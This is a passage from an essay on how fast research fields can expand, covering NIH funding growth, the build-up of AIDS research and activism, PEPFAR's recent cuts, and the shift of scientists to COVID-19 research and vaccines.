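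Their theoretical argument is about adjustment costs, the extra costs of changing size quickly. Suppose the cost of expanding by x in one year is k·x², where k is a constant. Expanding by X in equal steps over n years then costs n·k·(X/n)², or k·X²/n, so taking twice as long halves the cost. They accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better, as in an epidemic, when a slower expansion would save money but people would wait longer for a treatment.

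The larger problem came when growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen compare research to investment in factories, which rises while firms are expanding and drops once they have the capacity they want. A field of 1,000 researchers in which 5 percent leave each year must hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 people a year, it hires 150 in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it stops growing at 1,500, it needs only 75 a year. Hiring falls by more than half without any budget cut, just as students who joined during the expansion are finishing their training.

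NIH's budget fell in real terms. From 2003 to 2006, the agency maintained the real value of its grants but cut the number of new ones by 20 percent. It also cut the number of principal investigators (scientists who lead laboratories) on its own staff by 9 percent. Applications still increased, because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. Using applications to measure effort would therefore have shown growth while funding was falling in real terms.

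Young scientists suffered much of the harm. The number of postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate, had risen rapidly during the doubling, and postdocs now competed for fewer independent positions. Some of their difficulty began before the surge. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a sum to each grant for universities to hold in reserve, so that they can support researchers when budgets level off.

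## How activists and Congress built AIDS research

Health officials reported the first American cases of AIDS in June 1981, when research money was short. NIH's purchasing power fell by 5.6 percent in fiscal 1981 and 6.1 percent the next year, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). Some scientists started work anyway. NIH's own hospital admitted its first AIDS patient in September 1981. That month the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, co-sponsored a conference on AIDS-related infections and Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that many early patients had.

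For two years, the money for this work came out of other research. Congress first added money in July 1983, in a supplemental bill that provided about $9 million of the $21.7 million NIH spent on AIDS that fiscal year. NIH's hospital admitted its first AIDS patient three months after the first reports of the disease, while the first dedicated appropriation took 25 months. NIH did not spend $100 million a year on AIDS until fiscal 1986, which began more than four years after those reports.

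### From $4 million to $1.1 billion

Growth accelerated after Congress began to earmark AIDS money, reserving a set amount for it in the regular budgets of NIH's institutes. The Institute of Medicine dates the start of earmarking to 1986, but it also describes fiscal 1990 as the first year without an earmark since 1984, so the practice may have begun a little earlier. The table's NIH figures come from the Institute of Medicine, and its figures for all federal research on HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, come from Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance*.

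| Year | Federal HIV research ($ million) | NIH spending on AIDS ($ million) | AIDS share of NIH budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.1% |
| 1983 | 24 | 21.7 | 0.5% |
| 1984 | 47 | 44.1 | 1.0% |
| 1985 | 84 | 63.7 | 1.2% |
| 1986 | 193 | 134.7 | 2.5% |
| 1987 | 344 | 260.9 | 4.2% |
| 1988 | 659 | 473.3 | 7.2% |
| 1989 | 937 | 602.3 | 8.4% |
| 1990 | 1,142 | 740.5 | 9.8% |

NIH's AIDS spending grew by 111 percent in 1986, 94 percent in 1987 and 81 percent in 1988, then by about 25 percent a year over the next two years.

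Federal spending on AIDS research grew 286-fold between 1982 and 1990, with a doubling time of 0.98 years. Measured from 1984, it grew 24-fold, with a doubling time of 1.30 years. Starting in 1982 makes the growth factor twelve times larger, although spending rose by only $43 million between 1982 and 1984, less than 4 percent of the total increase. The 1984 base is probably better for estimating how fast a working research programme can expand, because the 1982 figure mostly reflects how little research was being done.

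Spending kept growing after the surge and reached $1,738 million in 1997, but by then its doubling time had lengthened to more than eleven years, without adjusting for inflation.

Relabelling affects the later figures. *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (Johnson, 1998) shows NIH's AIDS money rising 30 percent in fiscal 1992, from $807 million to $1,047 million. That year the government abolished a separate agency for drug abuse and mental health and divided its work between NIH and a new agency. Across all three agencies, the increase was only 3 percent. NIH had also slightly widened its definition of AIDS research in 1990 to include closely related work in immunology and microbiology. Until then it had kept the definition narrow to encourage established researchers to move into the field.

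### Why waiting for proposals was too slow

NIH normally lets scientists decide what to propose. A panel of specialists scores each application, an advisory council reviews it, and the money arrives about nine months after the application. This works when a field already has researchers with ideas waiting for funds, but AIDS had no such field in 1981. After its September conference that year, the National Cancer Institute began drafting a request for applications, an invitation to propose work on a stated topic. It issued the request in August 1982 and made the first awards in March 1983, even though reviewers voted by post to save time.

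As pressure from the public and Congress grew, NIH relied more on methods that let its own staff choose the work. In 1982 its own laboratories received 47 percent of its AIDS money, compared with 12 percent of its non-AIDS money. Contracts, under which NIH specifies the work it wants done, made up 53 percent of AIDS spending in 1986, compared with about 5 percent of non-AIDS spending. NIH also added money to existing grants on sexually transmitted diseases, invited more applications on topics it chose, and set up large cooperative agreements in which its staff helped direct the research. In 1988 Congress required NIH to decide on AIDS applications within six months.

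Some of the early work was weak. Of the 30 AIDS grants that the Cancer Institute funded in 1983, ten had scores between 251 and 300. Lower scores were better, and 150 to 200 counted as excellent. By 1989, AIDS applications scored about as well as others. Researchers had also begun to propose more of the work themselves. Between fiscal 1987 and 1988, unsolicited applications to NIH's infectious-disease institute rose from 150 to more than 400, while solicited ones fell from 250 to 130. The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted that a fast response had needed central direction, but recommended a return to researchers' own proposals for the long term.

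A shortage of staff limited AIDS work at NIH more than a shortage of money did. The White House budget office capped the number of people NIH could employ, regardless of how much Congress appropriated. Of the 235 full-time posts for AIDS work in 1986, only nine were new, and the rest were moved from other work. That year the infectious-disease institute's new AIDS division had four people to administer $52.3 million. By 1988 it had 42 people to administer $203.2 million. They typically worked 80-hour weeks, and a third of them left each year.

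Researchers were also becoming scarce outside NIH. In 1987, the immunochemist Paul Naylor called for the research budget to triple. About a year later he told Pendlebury, in *AIDS In The USA*, that spending was approaching the most that the available researchers and technicians could use effectively. This is only one scientist's view, but it fits Romer's point that money buys little extra research when the number of researchers is fixed.

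### What the money went to, and when the drugs arrived

In 1984, 73 percent of NIH's AIDS money went to studying what caused the disease, how it spread and how it damaged the body, and 17 percent went to treatment research. By 1990, treatment had the largest share, at about 40 percent ($306 million). Research on how the disease spreads and develops received a third ($254 million), and vaccines received 11 percent ($84 million).

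NIH spent very little on changing behaviour, although behaviour is how most people catch HIV. In a separate breakdown of its 1990 appropriation, behavioural research received $4.8 million, less than 1 percent of the total, and only $0.6 million of that was for preventing risky behaviour. Other federal agencies had prevention programmes, so the national imbalance was smaller than NIH's. The Institute of Medicine still named behavioural research as an area that deserved much more.

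The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987. By the end of fiscal 1986 the government had spent $352 million on HIV research, and most of the surge was still to come. AZT came quickly because much of the necessary research had already been done. The "War on Cancer" of the 1970s had funded research on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs, and scientists identified AZT with methods designed to screen cancer drugs. Redeploying this knowledge and these methods would have taken much longer if the cause of AIDS had been an unfamiliar kind of microbe.

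AZT alone helped patients only for a time, because the virus became resistant to it. A combination of several drugs, which came into general use in 1996, turned HIV into a manageable condition. By then the government had spent more than $10 billion on HIV research, about thirty times what it had spent before AZT. It is hard to say how much that money contributed, because drug companies developed the new medicines but relied on what publicly funded scientists had learned about the virus. Budget growth was a poor predictor of results, since the first drug came near the start of the steep growth and the effective treatment came several years after growth had slowed.

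### How activists gained influence

The surge in AIDS research began before ACT UP, the best-known group of AIDS activists, formed in New York in March 1987. NIH's AIDS spending had already more than doubled the year before. Gay organisations and some members of Congress had pressed for money since the early 1980s, and in July 1985 the public learned that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS. Cases were also rising fast, so it is difficult to separate the effects of these factors. Congress's role is clearer. From 1982 to 1989 it always appropriated much more for AIDS than the administration had requested, according to *AIDS Research at the NIH* (Gonsalves and Harrington, 1992), a report for the Treatment Action Group, which had recently split from ACT UP.

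Activists had a more distinctive influence on how the research was done. They first accused the FDA of approving drugs too slowly, and in October 1988 ACT UP blockaded its headquarters. They then won wider access to drugs still under study through a program called Parallel Track. After that they turned to the design of clinical trials, and by 1992 to basic research.

The sociologist Steven Epstein, in *Impure Science* (1996), explains why scientists came to listen to activists who mostly had no scientific training. Activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers on technical points. They could also speak for the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers. Patients who thought a trial's rules unfair might refuse to join, or secretly take other drugs and spoil the results, so researchers had a scientific reason to design trials that patients would accept.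 Some statisticians already wanted trials to admit a broader range of patients, and activists strengthened their side in a debate among researchers. Activists eventually gained voting seats on the committees of NIH's main network for AIDS drug trials.

In a report for the Treatment Action Group, Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington reviewed NIH's whole AIDS programme, including summaries of 2,625 grants and contracts. They complained that 18 institutes, centres and divisions ran separate programmes with nobody in charge, and that Congress ordered new work without paying for it. In 1990, for example, Congress earmarked $40 million for research on children with AIDS but provided no new money, so NIH took it from trials in adults. Gonsalves and Harrington wanted to give one official power over AIDS budgets across the institutes. A 1993 law gave NIH's Office of AIDS Research responsibility for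 planning and funding the whole programme, though other bodies had also called for better coordination. Congress soon began to dispute how much control the office should have.

Their scientific judgement was less reliable. Gonsalves and Harrington doubted the value of faster approval if it only produced more drugs similar to AZT, naming 3TC as an example. They preferred treatments that acted on the immune system. 3TC became a standard part of the combinations that worked in 1996, and treatment since then has relied on drugs that attack the virus. But few scientists expected a breakthrough in 1992 either, and the report's call for more basic research was close to the Institute of Medicine's recommendation a year earlier.

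### Advocacy and "dollars per death"

Groups for other diseases copied the AIDS activists. The number of large non-profits working on disease advocacy rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied federal research money for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She found that diseases received more money as they gained non-profits and as their advocates spent more on lobbying. Each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the following year.

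#MEAction's *Research* (2018), an appeal by a patients' charity, presented this result as a reason to donate, and one supporter hoped the government would multiply her gift by 25. The result doesn't justify that hope. Advocates may lobby hardest when they can already see that Congress is interested in their disease, in which case some of the money would have come anyway. The average return on past lobbying may also differ from the return on the next donation. And because Best's data begin in 1989, they cannot show how much activism contributed to the growth of AIDS research before then.

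Complaints that AIDS received too much research money began early. In 1984 Rose Kushner, an advocate for breast cancer research, pointed out that NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012). Advocates for other diseases later compared "dollars per death". By fiscal 1998 NIH was spending $1.61 billion on AIDS, more than the $1.5 billion that its heart, lung and blood institute spent on everything other than AIDS.

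Kushner's comparison partly reflects timing. A new epidemic has few patients, so almost any serious research programme will look expensive per patient, and waiting for that ratio to fall would mean waiting for more people to become infected. Deaths also lag years behind infections, so the current toll is a poor guide to what an infectious disease will do if nobody stops it.

The Institute of Medicine also objected to counting deaths alone, because AIDS mostly killed young people. It used years of potential life lost before age 65, so a death at 35 counts as 30 years and a death at 70 as none. In 1987 AIDS accounted for 432,000 such years, compared with 1.8 million for cancer and 1.5 million for heart disease. Stroke killed more people than AIDS but accounted for only 246,000. Forecasts put the AIDS figure at 1.2 to 1.4 million for 1991. On those forecasts, NIH's 1991 AIDS budget came to roughly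 $570 to $670 per year of life lost. The Cancer Institute's 1990 budget for work other than AIDS, about $1.5 billion, came to roughly $830 per year of life lost to cancer in 1987.

AIDS does not look overfunded on this measure, but the measure favours AIDS because it ignores deaths after 65. Neither ratio shows where another dollar would have done the most good, which also depends on how promising the research is. For this reason, NIH preferred to set priorities by scientific opportunity.

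It is also unclear whether AIDS research took money from research on other diseases. The Institute of Medicine found little reason to think it did in the 1980s, because officials treated the AIDS budget separately and funding for other NIH research mostly kept growing in real terms. However, other research had 165 fewer staff posts in 1989 than in 1981.

Best found that NIH funding came to follow mortality more closely over time, as arguments over dollars per death led policymakers to press the agency to justify the differences between diseases. Lung and liver cancer gained less funding than their death tolls would predict, probably because people blame the patients for smoking or drinking. Pancreatic cancer is also at a disadvantage because many patients die too soon to campaign.

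### PEPFAR and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Most people with HIV live outside rich countries, and few of them could afford the new drugs. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which pays for treatment and prevention abroad. By August 2024 it had provided $120 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief*. amfAR's *PEPFAR Program Status* reports that the program was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people in over 50 countries by January 2025.

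The US government estimated in 2023 that PEPFAR had saved 25 million lives, and Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026), in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, give the usual figure as 26 million. These totals depend on a model of how many people would have died without the programme, which requires assumptions about how much other donors and national governments would have paid. A total in the millions is easy to believe, because untreated HIV is nearly always fatal and PEPFAR has treated millions of people for years, but the exact number is less certain. At $120 billion, the 25 million estimate implies a cost of $4,800 per life saved.

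On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It then ordered work to stop, cancelled many awards and dismantled USAID, the aid agency that had run much of PEPFAR. Congress cut PEPFAR's appropriation by only 2 percent, from $4.725 billion for fiscal 2025 to $4.634 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026). But American funding for HIV work abroad fell by 26 percent in 2025, according to UNAIDS figures in The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. Downs expected programmes to outlast public interest, and PEPFAR's appropriations did so for two decades, but patients benefit only if the executive branch spends the money.

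Treatment held up better than prevention. A State Department official called PEPFAR's results "very, very good" because it was treating about as many people at the end of 2025 as a year before. But Miolene (2026), in *Real PEPFAR figures show decline*, points to sharp falls in testing, prevention and diagnoses. Prevention spending fell by 51 percent in a year, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *1,700 sites closed, 77,000 fewer children received PEPFAR-supported treatment after PEPFAR disruption* (2026). In countries supported by the Global Fund, an international body that also pays for HIV programmes, the number of people on treatment rose by 1.3 million in 2025, while 300,000 fewer received preventive drugs, according to TimesLIVE's *Aid cuts threaten disease prevention progress, warns Global Fund chief* (2026).

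AIDS deaths worldwide still fell, from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025. The decline is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because illness resulting from this year's missed tests and new infections will mostly come later. UNAIDS also warns that its estimates do not yet capture the full effect.

The administration is replacing the old system with five-year agreements under which countries gradually take over the cost. It has signed about 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. phases out $45-million annual support for Namibia HIV program* (2026), though Ghana and Zimbabwe refused theirs over access to health data. EATG's *KFF* reports that combined American and Global Fund support to 29 of the countries with agreements will fall by an estimated 24 percent between 2026 and 2029. Namibia, which will fund its own programme after 2027, is among the better prepared, since 96 percent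 of Namibians with HIV know their status and nearly all of those are on treatment. IBTimes UK's *Leaked State Department Budget Shows $888M Moving to US Firms* (2026) describes plans for fiscal 2026 that would also end country-level health aid to Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, where governments have far less capacity to take over.

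## How scientists and companies switched to COVID-19

When Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases at the end of 2019, PubMed, the main index of medical papers, was adding fewer than 80 relevant articles a month, according to *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature*. PubMed added 4,459 in April 2020 and 8,985 in May.

Output then levelled off, at a rate that depends on which papers are counted. *COVIDScholar* (Trewartha, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2020) counted 91 papers in January, 7,135 in April and about 8,000 a month from May. *One-Year In* (Wagner, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used a larger collection but left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It counted 32,384 publications from April to June, or about 10,800 a month, and nearly the same number in each of the next two quarters. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues,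 2025) also counted about 10,000 journal articles a month from May, when scientists posted more than 4,000 preprints too. Output reached this plateau about five months after the first report, whereas AIDS researchers waited 25 months for their first dedicated appropriation.

*How the scientific community responded to the COVID-19 pandemic* shows publications rising above the plateau to a new high of 20,505 in March 2021, after cases had surged again. Whitaker and colleagues describe journal output as steady until the end of 2022, but their totals average about 14,300 articles a month in 2021.

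New money probably explains little of the early growth. Congress passed two laws in March 2020 that each provided more than $1 billion for coronavirus research, but scientists rarely win a grant, do the work and publish it within two months. Only 35 percent of the papers in Wagner and colleagues' collection acknowledged any funding. Many of the first publications were quick to write. *Covid-19 pandemic and the unprecedented mobilisation of scholarly efforts* (Haghani and Bliemer, 2020) found that only about half of those indexed by late May were full-length articles, and most of the rest were letters, editorials, notes and reviews. Journals also contributed to the growth by accepting COVID-19 papers much faster than usual. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aviv-Reuven and Rosenfeld, 2021) found that they did this partly by delaying papers on other subjects.

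### Who moved

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel et al., 2021) found that 720,801 people had authored at least one COVID-19 publication by August 2021, more than 7 percent of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. In 2020, 245,222 authors with at least five full papers in their careers published on COVID-19. By the same measure, HIV research never attracted more than 17,968 newcomers in one year.

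Almost all of this effort came from existing researchers who switched from other topics. Among established authors, those in emergency and critical care medicine were the most likely to work on COVID-19 (37 percent), followed by those in anaesthesiology (34 percent), virology (32 percent), epidemiology (31 percent) and applied ethics (30 percent). Even in physics and astronomy, 1.7 percent did so, which was more than 5,000 people. Highly cited scientists were about twice as likely to take part as established authors generally, although they had less need of a new subject.

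For 28 percent of the authors, most of their COVID-19 work fell outside their three most-published subfields. Ioannidis and colleagues mention a solar-cell expert who published on infections among hospital staff. They worry that such authors often lacked basic knowledge of the subject, and that reviewers with the same gaps missed their mistakes. But a field's distance from virology is a poor measure of an author's competence, since an expert on second-language teaching may have had good reason to write about how school closures affected lessons.

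The count of authors exaggerates how much effort moved to COVID-19, because it includes people who added their names to a single letter, and Ioannidis and colleagues could not tell whether authors had given up their earlier work. Wagner and colleagues give a lower figure of 156,000 researchers for 2020, still seven times the number who had worked on coronaviruses before (about 22,000).

### What other research lost

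Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research in the Life Sciences*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on publications. They sorted 3.4 million papers from 2018 to 2020 into about 19,000 fields, using PubMed's subject headings. A field counted as COVID-related if more than 5 percent of its papers also dealt with COVID-19 (11 percent for the analysis of clinical trials). They then fitted this model:

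ln Y = β₁ + β₂·COVID + β₃·T + β₄·(COVID × T)

Y is a field's output in a given year, with each paper weighted by the average citations of its journal. COVID is 1 for fields related to COVID-19 and 0 for others, T marks the year, and β₄ is the difference-in-differences estimate. The first two columns of figures below show changes between 2019 and 2020, calculated from the regression coefficients. The last column gives β₄, which compares 2020 with 2018, and the multiplier it implies.

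| Type of paper | Other fields | COVID-related fields | β₄ (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% | +82% | 0.617 (1.9) |
| Open access | −5% | +142% | 0.919 (2.5) |
| Acknowledging a grant | −28% | +32% | 0.622 (1.9) |
| On clinical trials | −33% | +122% | 1.165 (3.2) |

The multipliers overstate how much research the pandemic added, because the pandemic also reduced output in the comparison group. Output in those other fields had grown by 25 percent in 2019. Had it grown at the same rate in 2020, it would have been 28 percent higher by the end of the year than it was. Measured against their own 2019 growth, the COVID-related fields were 48 percent above trend, rather than the 85 percent that β₄ implies. These trends are uncertain because they are based on only one year of earlier growth.

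The large falls in the last two rows are also less certain than they look. Indexers add some information about papers by hand, months late, and Riccaboni and Verginer's data stop at the end of 2020, so some of this information may be missing for that year's papers. Trials reported in 2020 had mostly enrolled their patients earlier, so a fall in reports does not mean that a third of trials stopped. Riccaboni and Verginer's best evidence of diversion is that COVID-related papers cited a disproportionate number of grants from before 2020, which were not awarded for work on COVID-19.

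Laboratory closures and childcare would have taken time from other scientists even if none of their colleagues had switched to COVID-19. For *Loss of New Ideas*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 6,982 American and European research leaders in January 2021. The third who had worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change in their hours, papers or new projects. The rest had started 36 percent fewer projects than in 2019, or about one fewer each, and women and parents of young children reported the largest falls. The decline was similar in nearly all disciplines, including those that need no laboratory, which suggests that something most scientists shared, such as isolation or exhaustion, mattered more than competition from COVID-19 research for money or equipment. Publications fell less because scientists could still write up finished work. If Gao and colleagues are right, part of the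 decline in research would appear only years later, as fewer papers.

### The price of changing topic

In ordinary times, it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much by studying competitions in which NIH offered grants for work on a stated topic. Entering one can mean moving away from one's existing research, so scientists' choices about which to enter show how much expected money makes up for a move of a given size. Myers's summary in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) puts the cost of a 30 percent change of direction at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant pays. According to the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a "qualitatively small" change of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds. Myers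 also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Scientists switched to COVID-19 in 2020 for much less than Myers's price. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate of $14 billion for direct research on COVID-19 up to June 2021, which comes to less than $20,000 per author. This was enough partly because many authors made only a small contribution and then returned to their own subjects. Continuing their usual work had also become less attractive, at least for scientists locked out of their laboratories, and the rewards for switching were unusually high. By March 2023, the average COVID-19 article from 2020 to 2022 had 16 citations, compared with four for the average article on anything else. Many scientists also wanted to help. Myers's price is therefore a better guide to the cost of redirecting research toward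 a hazard that stays in the background than toward an emergency that affects scientists everywhere they live.

Moving to a new area can also lower the quality of the work. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025 by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, compared the journals a new paper cites with those its authors had cited in their recent work, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). Of the papers whose authors had hardly moved, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of papers whose authors had moved furthest. COVID-19 papers drew many citations whoever wrote them, but they too had less impact the further their authors had moved.

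Scientists who have run out of ideas may be more likely to change subject, and that alone could produce a gap. The COVID-19 result helps answer this objection, because the pandemic drew people away from their subjects whether or not their earlier work was going well. Citations may also undervalue outsiders unknown to the field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have not yet built a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. Applicants who changed field and were admitted were still less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to do exceptional work.

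Two other studies seem to contradict Hill and colleagues. *Become a better you* (2021) found that the scientists who changed direction most between their early and late papers also gained most in citations. But these scientists had much of their careers to learn the new subject, and those who moved and failed may have left science before writing any late papers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed authors at two large machine-learning conferences while the field was turning to deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Scientists who kept to their old topics were cited less, and the popularity of the new topics explained only about a fifth of the difference. Changing topics may therefore increase citations when the change is gradual or when the whole field is moving the same way. The switch to COVID-19 was sudden, and it took many authors outside their own field.

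### Thousands of trials and a few answers

Most clinical trials of COVID-19 treatments could not have settled whether the treatment worked. *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), a review by Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA, found that only a small minority of trial arms (groups of patients who receive a particular treatment) were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable result.

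Size matters because most useful drugs save a small share of patients. The British RECOVERY trial gave dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, to 2,104 people in hospital with COVID-19 and compared them with 4,321 who received the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9 percent of the first group and 25.7 percent of the second had died. A standard formula gives the number of patients each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference:

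n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 7.84 follows from the 80 percent chance and the usual 5 percent standard of significance. The formula gives about 3,700 patients in each group. A hospital that ran its own trial with 100 patients in each group would expect 26 deaths in one and 23 in the other, and chance alone typically shifts that difference by about six deaths. The hospital would most likely have learned nothing from its trial, but 37 such hospitals could have answered the question by running one trial together.

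RECOVERY reached this size because it was simple. Doctors in hospitals across the National Health Service enrolled patients with a short form, a computer randomly assigned them to one of several treatments or to usual care, and the main outcome was survival after 28 days. The trial began in March 2020. In early June, it showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were prescribing and many small trials were testing, did not help patients in hospital. On 16 June, it announced that dexamethasone had cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41.4 to 29.3 percent. Britain's national health service could run such a trial, and officials urged hospitals to join it. In many other countries, research teams were free to design their own trials, and many did.

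The quality of the wider literature is harder to judge. Ioannidis and colleagues did not assess it themselves, but they cite surveys that found weak methods in many kinds of COVID-19 study, and they think that perhaps even the large majority of the papers were poor. COVID-19 preprints were about as likely as other preprints from the pandemic to appear in a journal within a year (22 percent compared with 22.6 percent), though both rates were below the 32 percent that Whitaker and colleagues give for preprints from 2019.

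### Eleven months to a vaccine

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10–11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 13 January | NIH and the American company Moderna settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, begin trials in tens of thousands of people |
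| 9 and 16 November | The two trials report their first results, both above 90 percent effectiveness |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it, and Moderna's a week later |

Moderna and NIH designed their vaccine in two days because they already had most of the components. Their vaccine, like Pfizer and BioNTech's, contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. The patient's cells follow these instructions to produce a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Untreated mRNA causes inflammation and breaks down quickly. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 that changing one of its building blocks reduces the inflammation, and other researchers had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells.

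The second part came from research on an earlier coronavirus. The protein, called the spike, changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape are much less useful. Scientists working on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which appeared in 2012, found that replacing two of the protein's building blocks locks it in the earlier shape. They published this in 2017, and both companies used the same two changes in 2020. As with AZT, the first AIDS drug, the quick result depended on years of earlier work whose funders could not have known they would need it.

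Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, shortened the later stages of development by paying companies to overlap their trials and build factories at the same time. Normally, a company waits for the results of one trial before it pays for the next, and builds factories only when it expects approval. The programme also ordered doses that might prove worthless. Moderna alone received about $1 billion for research and development and $1.5 billion in advance purchases, according to Wagner and colleagues.

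The reasoning behind manufacturing early is simple to write down. If production costs K, the vaccine works with probability p, and having doses sooner is worth B, then starting before the results are in is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × K

The money is wasted only if the vaccine fails, because a successful vaccine needs the factories anyway. With a one-in-five chance of success, the earlier doses must be worth more than four times the cost of making them to justify the risk. They easily are in a pandemic that is killing thousands of people a day and keeping economies closed. But most of that value goes to the public, so a company that counts only its own profits will wait unless a government pays.

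The programme was only part of the reason for the record time. The first of the two vaccines to be authorised came from Pfizer and BioNTech. Pfizer took none of the programme's development money, and BioNTech's public support came from Germany. Pfizer did accept an order in July for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, payable once the vaccine was authorised and delivered. The programme probably mattered more for Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, and for how many doses existed by early 2021. The rapid spread of infection also helped, because a vaccine trial ends only when enough of its volunteers have caught the disease.

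Expected sales alone would not have drawn this much research. In *What Drives Innovation?* (2022), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared the number of clinical trials for different diseases with the size of the market for treatments. Across diseases, the elasticity was about one half, so a market four times as large attracts about twice as many trials. COVID-19 had 7 to 20 times as many trials as this relationship predicts. Public institutions ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials.

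Agarwal and Gaule also found that the total number of new trials rose by 38 percent in 2020, with little decline in trials for other diseases. This is more encouraging than Riccaboni and Verginer's result, and it is probably the better guide to whether COVID-19 displaced other trials, because new trials reflect current effort better than published reports do. But a count of trials gives a hopeless trial the same weight as RECOVERY, so the extra effort was worth much less than the multiple of 7 to 20 suggests.

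### After the emergency

Coronavirus research had already had two smaller surges. Haghani and Bliemer show that publications jumped after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in 2002, rose until 2004 and then declined until 2012. MERS brought a second, smaller rise, which lasted until 2015. Still, Wagner and colleagues report that the field's output doubled between 2008 and 2018, growing about as fast as the biological sciences in general. The paper on the stabilised MERS spike came out two years into the second decline. A modest group that kept working after most of the attention had gone contributed more to the vaccines than one would expect from the size of either surge.

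COVID-19 research has also passed its peak. Scientists posted 32,183 preprints about COVID-19 in 2020 and 13,879 in 2022, or 43 percent as many. The number of journal articles fell by only 12 percent from its 2021 peak to 2022, but many of the 2022 articles reported work from earlier in the pandemic.

Money to prepare for the next pandemic was harder to get than money to respond to COVID-19. In September 2021, the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, with more than a third going to vaccines. It aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Congress never funded this plan, although it had passed its first COVID-19 law in two days. A law of December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but did not provide the plan's budget.

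The US government has since reversed some of this effort. In May 2025, the health department cancelled Moderna's contract for a vaccine against pandemic influenza, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways and that the money should go to other types of vaccine. Vaccinated people did still catch COVID-19, but the vaccines prevented a great many deaths, and mRNA's main advantage in an emergency is how quickly a company can redesign a vaccine. Companies will keep using mRNA where they see a market, as in cancer treatment, but they have much less reason to pay for vaccines against viruses that may never spread.

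Governments have also tried to agree before the next pandemic on what countries and companies would share. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations that January. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes, and participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of that for free. Poorer countries wanted a firm promise in return for their samples because richer countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Drug companies feared that conditions on access to samples and sequences would slow their work, which in 2020 had started from a sequence that anyone could download.

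The negotiators could not agree on the details, so they left them to an annex, which the Assembly asked to receive in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

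## How expertise in nuclear strategy and arms control was built

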